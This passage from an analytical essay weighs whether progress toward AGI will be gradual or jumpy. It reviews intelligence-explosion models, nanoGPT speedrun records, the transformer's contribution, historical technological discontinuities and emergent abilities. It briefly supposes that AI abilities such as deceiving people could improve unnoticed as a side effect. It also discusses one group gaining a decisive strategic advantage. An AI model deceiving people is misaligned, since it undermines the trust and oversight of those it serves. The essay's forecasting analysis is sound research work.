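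*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, gives such limits even more weight. It leaves open whether superhuman AI would make AI research three times or a thousand times as productive. A factor of three is more likely if researchers must do a lot of routine work and wait for results before each new idea, and a factor of a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs that existing data already support. Because training runs and experiments take time and money, the essay expects the period when AI is slightly better than people to last for years, if not decades. Its description of AI as unable to handle novel problems is out of date, but the argument about experiments doesn't depend on it.

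In practice, the supply of computing power would probably keep growing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, where 1 is the threshold. If better AI also earns money that buys more chips, and this adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

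In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model's output becomes infinite within six years. Work that AI can't do would slow this down. If people still had to do a tenth of the research at their present speed, research as a whole could never become more than ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Their finding depends heavily on that condition, and there is little evidence on which tasks will prove hardest to automate.

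### How long each generation lasts

Even with plenty of computing power, a large training run can take three months or more. But Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can make the next run ten times as large in effective terms and still complete it in a third of the time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that this can go on indefinitely. Ord's key quantity is the generation time, which is how long an improvement in AI takes to produce the next one. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be extremely fast but never becomes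 infinite.

Ord illustrates the mechanism with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings are unchanged. After that, speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold gain each year.

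A minimum generation time would give people at least that long to study each intermediate system while it is the best available, but it could also make the steps between systems larger. Ord warns that if each release is a much bigger improvement on the last, society loses the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. If AI has been improving tenfold with every release, another tenfold improvement is on trend and doesn't count as a jump, but there may still be no finished system halfway between the two releases.

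The public might see even fewer of the steps. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about the latest systems, but may also be more motivated to believe in them.

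### A short lead that covers more progress

Fast progress could also give one group a decisive strategic advantage without any jump. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the size of its advantage depends on how much progress happens in three months. At the present rate, with software efficiency tripling each year, the leader's software would be about 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 16 times as efficient. A rival can make up for the first gap by using 30% more chips, but few rivals could obtain 16 times as many.

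The gap also depends on r. In the earlier example with β = 1, suppose a rival follows the same path one month behind the leader. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's. When the leader completes its tenth, the ratio is about 21 if r is 1.3, still 2 if r is 1, and 1.1 if r is 0.7. Strong diminishing returns would therefore let the rival nearly catch up, while weaker ones would leave it further behind, even though both make the same improvements in the same order.

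The rival might not have to repeat all that work, however, because it could copy published methods, hire the leader's staff or steal the software. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. But copying would have to speed up along with research to have the same effect as today. A rival that needs two months to copy an advance falls only slightly behind when doublings take six months, but far behind when they take five days.

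A large lead in software also wouldn't immediately become a lead in power, because even a superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, factories and supplies of specialized materials before it could give its owners new weapons. Cyber operations are an exception because most of the work is digital, and Chan and colleagues single them out as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They add that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack the leader first, so the race could become dangerous well before anyone had an overwhelming advantage.

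## How large the individual advances in AI have been

Davidson's model and the research equation both leave open whether one late advance might be very large. The most direct evidence is the record of past advances. If a few of them produced most of the progress so far, another large one shortly before AGI would be less surprising.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented record of individual advances comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a fixed score at predicting text from web pages. The contest began in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes.

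Kwa's argument with Ruthenis relied on an early count from this contest, in which 21 innovations made training 15 times faster, or about 14% each. The contest's own list of records, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives a similar figure. It has 21 entries up to January 2025, but the first is the starting program, so the 20 improvements gained about 15% each. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, when the fastest time was 1.43 minutes. Training was then 31 times faster than at the start, a gain of about 4.6% per record, but hardly any period of the contest was close to this average.

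| Period | Improvements | Combined speedup | Average speedup of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 15.3 times | 15% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 2.1 times | 1.3% |

(The two speedups multiply to slightly more than 31 because a rule change in between added about four seconds to the record.)

So far, this is what the low-hanging-fruit model predicts, but progress in the early period was fairly lumpy. The period's five largest steps made training five times faster, and the other fifteen together made it about three times faster. The largest, a package of four changes to the language model and its starting values, increased training speed by 47%. Two more increased it by 43% each. One tuned the learning rate and changed how the model represents word positions, and the other adopted FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that let the model use much longer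 stretches of preceding text. A set of added connections between layers, with some smaller changes, increased speed by 32%.

The fifth was the Muon optimizer, which gained 26%. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Muon let the model learn as much from about a third less text. It had more influence outside the contest than the four larger steps, because developers of much bigger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it.

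METR also rated each record by how non-obvious its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, and deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that by only 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. Adopting FlexAttention mostly meant switching to a library that someone else had written. In this contest, the difficulty of an idea was a poor guide to how much it would add. Most of the early records also imported or adapted known techniques, so the large early gains came partly from updating an outdated program with existing research.

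By 2025, progress on the NanoGPT speedrun had come to depend on many small improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind that drop, worth between half a second and four seconds each. In May 2026, three Yale students tried about two dozen ideas, most of which made training worse, and cut 0.6 seconds from a record of about 82 seconds. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, one of them, djdumpling (2026), called the program "a tight local optimum along nearly every direction we probed," but added that this applied only to directions people had already explored. An entirely new part only has to help, because it doesn't replace one that experts have already tuned for months.

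Five months later, the record had fallen to 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds in a single step by adding a new part. This sixfold speedup was larger than that of all the earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined, which came to a factor of 5.4. At the average pace of that period, the same gain would have taken about two years.

The method gives the model hints retrieved from n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or word fragments. The idea is fairly simple, and people used n-grams to predict text decades before the contest began. It was therefore available throughout two years of public competition in which entrants worked to save tenths of a second. This is a real example of case B, where a large advance comes after a long series of small ones.

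It is less clear how much this matters for AGI. METR warns that tricks that work only on small models probably won't transfer to the largest ones. N-gram hints could well be such a trick, since a large model has enough capacity to learn common phrases by itself. But shrinking advances are the usual evidence that a field has run out of large ones, and extrapolating from them here would have been wrong by a factor of six.

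### Where the gains in larger models came from

A 2013 review by the researcher Katja Grace, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered software for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem solving. Improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over several years. Grace considered the review's estimates of the speed of progress optimistic, because people are more likely to measure problems on which progress is fast.

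For language models, researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. They usually estimate it indirectly, by working out how much improvement the growth in computing power would explain and crediting the rest to better software. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, collects estimates that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Even an accurate total couldn't show whether the progress came from a few large advances or many small ones.

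Gundlach and colleagues, whose small-scale results Byrnes used, tried to measure how much each improvement contributed to the total gain. They started with a small transformer and reversed one improvement at a time, such as its optimizer or its way of representing word positions, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same score. Reversing most of these improvements increased the computing power needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and reversing a handful increased it by a factor close to 2.

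The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the older LSTM design, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when they combined the changes. If real advances overlap this much, multiplying their separate sizes, as in case A, exaggerates their combined effect.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some advances help larger models more. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can refer directly to any earlier word. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a lenient target score and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The other changes showed little or no such growth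 in their advantage.

Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
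| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row refers to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The finding is named after the model that demonstrated it.

If the breakdown is right, algorithmic progress has been extremely lumpy, with two advances supplying 88% of it. But the large numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, described it as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude." Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that few people have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and the difference could include many small innovations that they didn't test.

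Better training data is one likely candidate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. It tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold, again well below the product of the separate gains, which is about 44-fold.

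Much of the gain from data came from larger collections and better filtering, which looks more like a series of modest improvements than a key insight. But the experiment probably understates the value of model research. According to the podcast's write-up, much of that research kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect. Filtering may also matter less to large models, which have enough capacity to learn from messy text. The two breakdowns therefore disagree partly because they measure different things, and one of them does so at a scale where the transformer's advantage is still fairly small.

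### Was the transformer a jump?

Most of the parts of the transformer, the best candidate for a key insight in modern AI, existed before 2017. Translation systems that read one word at a time already used attention, the mechanism for referring back to earlier words. Other networks already used shortcut connections between layers and methods for keeping internal signals in a stable range. The new step was to remove the word-by-word reading and build the whole model around attention.

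The transformer could count as one bold decision or as the last of several advances. Gundlach and colleagues tested it as a package, so their 352-fold figure can't be divided among its parts. They also found that the refinements made after 2017 contributed much less, which counts against the idea that the transformer was the first of many similar steps.

Whether an advance causes a jump in efficiency depends on when its gains become available. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an advance that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in training runs of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in runs of 10²⁵. If developers discover it when they are training at the smaller scale, it looks like a 10% improvement. If they then increase computing power tenfold five times, the advantage grows by about 30% each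 time. A chart of efficiency would show years of steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody invented anything after the original advance.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer already improved efficiency about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. They also estimate that algorithms as a whole improved efficiency 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier study found 2.8-fold. At those rates, the transformer's gain would be a substantial jump, equal to four to six years of progress.

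But this figure compares a transformer that includes later refinements with a standard LSTM, and leaves out the improved LSTMs that researchers developed afterward. People at the time would have seen a smaller difference, probably closer to Kwa's observation that the trend in language models steepened by less than a factor of two. The transformer seems to have steepened the trend more than it caused a sudden jump, mainly because researchers found it when computing budgets were small and its advantage could grow with them.

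That explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because if researchers had overlooked the transformer until 2023, the whole 352-fold gain, equal to six to eight years of progress at the same two rates, would have been available almost at once. Ngo raised the same worry about methods that people overlook while computing power grows.

Researchers could overlook such an advance because they usually test ideas on small models first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers would reject them after a small test. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found algorithms suited to large scale because it was scaling up. Researchers working with ever larger models would have had the motive and the means to look for them. If so, a large advance of this kind is less likely to go unnoticed for long.

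### Gains since reasoning models

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems correctly.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, under five times what GPT-4 took. Larger training runs therefore can't explain much of the difference between those models and GPT-4.

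Kaplan's figures compare each model's pretraining loss with its score on a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and the index measures what the finished model can do. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), tabulates several examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

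The move to reasoning models looks like a large gain from one change in method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But the same kind of gain can also come in several steps. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly equal losses. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change in method roughly doubled each company's rate of progress once, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Its longer-lasting effect, like the transformer's, was on the rate of progress.

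Kaplan's claim that algorithms mattered most isn't by itself evidence that progress is lumpy, since thousands of small improvements could have produced the same total. Outsiders trying to measure recent advances also don't know what went into each model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report from 机器之心, notes that Kaplan's charts include an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a much higher index score than Anthropic's best public model. The improvement might come from a new key insight, many small advances or just more computing power.

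### Hanson's evidence from citations

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citations to compare advances in AI with those in other fields without identifying each advance. He argued that larger advances attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations.

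Hanson's data came from a paper in the journal *Science*, which found that the citation distributions for most disciplines fall on the same curve if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. For example, if the average is 10 citations in one field and 50 in another, similar shares of papers reach 100 citations in the first and 500 in the second. Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow the same curve, and said that a clear departure from it would change his mind. He gave no separate figures for machine learning, so this was more a proposed test than a result.

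Even a positive result would show only that AI is about as lumpy as other fields. The shared curve is roughly lognormal, so most papers get few citations and a small number get a great many. Hanson's broader claim that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances depends on other research.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of value. Hanson noted that they might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year might get 1,000 citations whether it improved efficiency by 10% or a hundredfold, and the curve would look the same in every field. He thought this unlikely and suggested patent values as a more direct test. One Overcoming Bias reader had a simpler explanation: the curve is the same across fields because nearly all citations come from universities, while companies keep their most valuable research secret. This objection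 has become stronger for AI because much of the important work now happens inside companies that don't publish their methods.

The post grew out of an argument about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games and surpassed the versions trained on them. Yudkowsky considered it strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, although two large advances in a row would be more persuasive. Hanson was right that one example proves little about frequency, and the same caution applies to Brunborg's record.

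A long run of small advances can rule out frequent large advances but not rare ones. Before 2026, nobody had made a sixfold improvement in the speedrun. If each new record had a 1% chance of being that large, a run of 76 records without one would have a probability of about 47%, and the next 76 would have a 53% chance of including at least one. Even if the chance were almost 4% per record, a run of 76 without one would still happen about one time in twenty. A single rare large advance would be enough to skip most of the intermediate systems before AGI.

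This calculation also assumes that future advances resemble past ones. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. The sizes of improvements to existing methods are very weak evidence about how much such an algorithm would add.

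## How often other technologies have jumped

AI has gone through few complete changes of method, so its record is a poor guide to how large the next one might be. Older technologies have gone through many more, as when steam replaced sail, aircraft replaced ships, and nuclear explosives far outdid chemical ones. A large last step to AGI would be fairly ordinary if such changes often put a technology decades ahead of its trend. If they rarely did, anyone who expects such a step needs a special reason.

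### Counting the jumps

The most thorough count of jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last substantially updated in April 2020. For each new data point in a trend, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years the new point was ahead of it.

Korzekwa (2020) gives the example of suspension bridges in *Description vs simulated prediction*. The record span grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, an average of 3.8 meters a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate.

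AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a non-random sample of trends. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for usable data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with an established trend. A point far above a sparse or noisy trend didn't qualify, because nobody could have extended that trend with confidence.

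| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps of more than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Jumps of more than 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 10 years | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of more than 100 years | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, because some events affected more than one trend. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German "Paris Gun" of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

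In a 2018 summary, AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps extremely low, after verifying about five that each equaled more than ten years of progress. After the full study, Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

In the study, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any one year, or roughly 1% over a decade. But on average, about 14% of a trend's total progress happened in these jumps. The 1% figure is a starting point for estimating whether AI will jump in the next ten years, while the 14% figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach human level in a jump, whenever that happens.

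Even 14% is well below the 32% of trends that had a large robust jump at some point. Grace told Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that a jump at one particular level of progress is much less likely than a jump somewhere in a technology's history.

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives went from roughly half to twice that of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, and other reasonable ways of extending the trend give more than 3,000.

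Early nuclear bombs barely reduced the cost of explosive power, if at all. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises this to about $111,000. TNT itself cost a little over $10,000 a ton in 1920, and the same explosive power from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. The comparison is rough, partly because the conventional figures cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb.

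It also leaves out the cost of delivery. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, noted that a nuclear weapon needs only one plane, while dropping many small bombs takes many planes, and that planes and crews seem to cost much more than the bombs. So the cost of destroying a city may have jumped even though the cost of explosive energy didn't.

AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people discovered nuclear weapons only after they were already worth building. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible, so nobody had weighed the investment and decided to wait. Grace therefore rejected one explanation that these figures seem to fit, AI Impacts' argument about the 500 m/s gun that people build a thing as soon as it is barely worth the money. The late discovery also leaves a gap in Christiano's argument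 from competition, because rivals can't race to build a worse version of something they don't know is possible.

Nuclear weapons are also unusual because the first version worked well. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes mostly cases in which the first version was nearly useless. The first laser, for example, didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Korzekwa thinks the bomb was different because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce materials. Without those constraints, its engineers would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon. Korzekwa suggests that a multibillion-dollar state project in AI could also skip the crude stage.

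### Crossing the Atlantic by steam and by air

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose gradually when steamships took the record from sailing ships, then made a very large jump when aircraft took it from steamships.

The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and shipowners had decades to watch steamships catch up and then pull ahead. The average speed of crossings under sail had taken roughly 300 years to double, while steamships doubled theirs in about 50. In AI Impacts' figures for carrying a military payload across the ocean, the largest jump by any steamship was the Oregon's in 1884, equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate.

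Airspeed records also rose smoothly. Between 1903 and 1976, they jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend only once, by 19 years in 1956. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it couldn't fly nearly that far, and planes kept getting faster while their range slowly grew toward the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop transatlantic flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years in the payload trend.

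The difference is that a steamship could make the crossing while it was still slower than its rivals, and a plane couldn't. Anyone who tracked the range and speed of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming, but someone who followed only the record for crossings would have had no warning. By then, engineers had been building, flying and crashing planes for 16 years. An important measure can therefore jump after a long series of weaker systems, as long as people study those systems before one crosses the threshold.

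AI Impacts considers a similar possibility for AI. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough in every respect for people to allow them on the road, they might be far better than humans at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they arrive. But AI Impacts argues that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another. Since replacements are common and large jumps are rare, this effect can't cause large jumps very often.

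The Atlantic record also sped up with each change of technology, and this is common. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers found a new family of materials in 1986. The next year, one of these materials caused a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the old rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If AI follows this pattern, progress after a jump would be faster than it was before.

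### Whether the Wright brothers had a secret

AI Impacts' airspeed trend begins with the Wright brothers, so it can't show whether their first flight was a leap. They built a series of gliders between 1900 and 1902. After the second flew even worse than the first, they built a wind tunnel, tested 200 wing designs and corrected mistakes in earlier calculations of lift and drag. Their third glider flew well, and they made hundreds of flights in it before adding an engine.

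Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2021 discussion about what the Wright brothers' success meant. As one participant summarized it, Yudkowsky would say that the brothers knew a secret, an important fact that gave them an edge because few others had discovered it. Christiano would say that many people could see roughly how to build an airplane, but few bothered because early ones were worth so little. Christiano granted that the brothers knew some things others didn't, but he thought making an invention valuable usually takes a great deal of work.

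Together with his argument about crowded fields, this implies that a small group is unlikely to find a secret like the Wrights' in a field as well funded as AI is now. Christiano expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew.

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought they might need only 20 or 200 people. He also argued that core research often gains little from more than about 50 researchers. If he is right, heavy spending improves the search for ideas much less than it seems to. The spending also buys computing power, which, as Ngo pointed out, can make an overlooked method a bigger leap when someone finds it.

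The Wright brothers can't settle this, because both sides agree that their field was small. The nanoGPT speedrun, where a simple idea gave a sixfold gain after two years of competition, also offered little money. Penicillin is a harder case for Christiano. It was extremely valuable, yet Korzekwa attributes a ten-year delay in its development largely to skepticism and misunderstanding. Even so, AI Impacts found no jump in the trend for syphilis deaths, since an earlier drug had already been a great improvement. Nuclear weapons are a harder case still, because governments cared a great deal about explosives long before anyone knew that fission was possible. Large budgets probably make it rarer for a field to overlook an easy gain, but they do much less to prevent jumps that depend on undiscovered science.

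### Objections to the base rate

Nuclear weapons jumped 7,000 years ahead of the trend in power per weight, but hardly at all in power per dollar. The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much as the measure. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and if that curve applied to all ships, the jump was only 11 to 13 years.

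Grace replies that progress tends to be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for every small improvement. The study gives this some support. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years. The six that tracked how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps exceeded a century. Anyone rich enough could order an enormous ship whether or not it was useful, and the Great Eastern lost money for years. But six trends are very few. The reply is also only partly reassuring about AI, because some dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people, may improve as a side effect of work on other abilities.

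In the interview with Filan, Grace described one way this could cause a jump. Suppose that after decades of progress in computer chess, someone writes the first program for "shmess," a game much like chess. Shmess programs might go from nothing to very good almost at once, because chess programmers had already done most of the work. A similar jump could happen when someone applies an AI system's existing skills to a task that nobody had tried.

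Measuring jumps in years creates another problem, because ten years covers far more progress in a fast-moving field. If algorithms make AI training 2.1 to 2.8 times as efficient each year, a ten-year jump would multiply efficiency by about 1,700 to 30,000. Even the transformer would not count as a ten-year jump, since its gain was worth four to six years of progress when it appeared. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years, but a much smaller jump could still leave safety researchers without the intermediate systems they hoped to study.

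AI Impacts accepts the objection that it selected trends with hindsight. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. One forecaster tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, and judged that 12 of them had a big jump at some point. The forecaster guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32% of the trends AI Impacts studied. This estimate is a useful but rough check, because it relies on one person's quick reading about each technology.

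Hindsight can also make progress look too smooth, as Yudkowsky complained. Korzekwa often found that little-known earlier advances reduced or eliminated a suspected jump. For instance, the laser was preceded by the argon flash, an explosively driven lamp from the 1940s. Such precursors are evidence of gradual technical progress, but people who had never heard of them would have had no warning from them.

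AI Impacts leaves out measures that start at zero, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years ahead of the trend in scooters. AGI might be a first of this kind and begin at a high level on something that matters. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit. This reasoning works well for the historical cases. Nuclear weapons were the first of their kind, and the power of explosives jumped with them. Airplanes were also a first, but they caused no such jump in travel until 1919. AI Impacts admits that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

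The most basic objection is that AI may differ too much from other technologies for their history to be a guide. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 who learned that a new kind of physics would make city-destroying bombs possible. He argued that the history of ships and buildings would be almost no help in estimating the bombs' power. He thought the history of steam engines and telescopes was similarly irrelevant to AGI, because human intelligence has already transformed the world once. He compared relying on that history to standing in a bookstore and worrying that it won't have a certain book because most stores don't sell books.

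Shah answered that a base rate is only a starting point, which one should revise after learning more about the technology. He used 5% as an illustrative figure and saw no reason to change it much for AI, since he doubted that AGI would involve anything comparable to new physics. Ngo added that great leaps of insight have historically been rare, and that people easily exaggerate how much a new technology differs from an old one. Those are good reasons for someone with no detailed theory of AGI to start with a low number. They are much weaker against Byrnes, who thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. If he is right, AGI would depend on something comparable to new physics, and Shah would have reason to raise his estimate.

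## Whether steady technical gains have given steady gains in ability

AI abilities could also jump without a new learning algorithm. Training methods and computing power might improve in small steps while some important ability stays near zero and then appears within a few months. Premise 3 of the five-step argument, that each advance adds only a little to what AI systems can do, would then be false even if no key insight were left to find. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models already show such jumps.

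### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was simple arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3 almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, and making them bigger hardly helped until they had about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

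Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right, just as the 100-step task requires every step to be right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

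In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct sums, its scores rose gradually with model size. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks just by scoring them more strictly.

The reply seems right about most of the early examples, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. People often need the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Partial credit is also hard to define for something no AI has done yet. A smooth measure that researchers find afterward would have given a warning only if someone had tracked it beforehand.

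Later work suggests that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found one possible reason why abilities can seem to appear suddenly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, a trained model tended to either have the ability or lack it, with little in between, and larger models succeeded more often. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 30% to 60% as models grow, the average over a hundred runs rises gradually, but someone who trains one model of each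 size would see a sudden change, such as two failures followed by a success. Companies can't afford to train their largest models a hundred times, so they would see the sudden change. These experiments used small models and fairly simple tasks, and nobody knows how often the same thing happens in the largest models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests is one way to avoid being misled by the scoring of any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty, and it estimates the difficulty of each from the results of models that took several of the same tests. Epoch AI used a standard formula of this kind for a related mathematics index:

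chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

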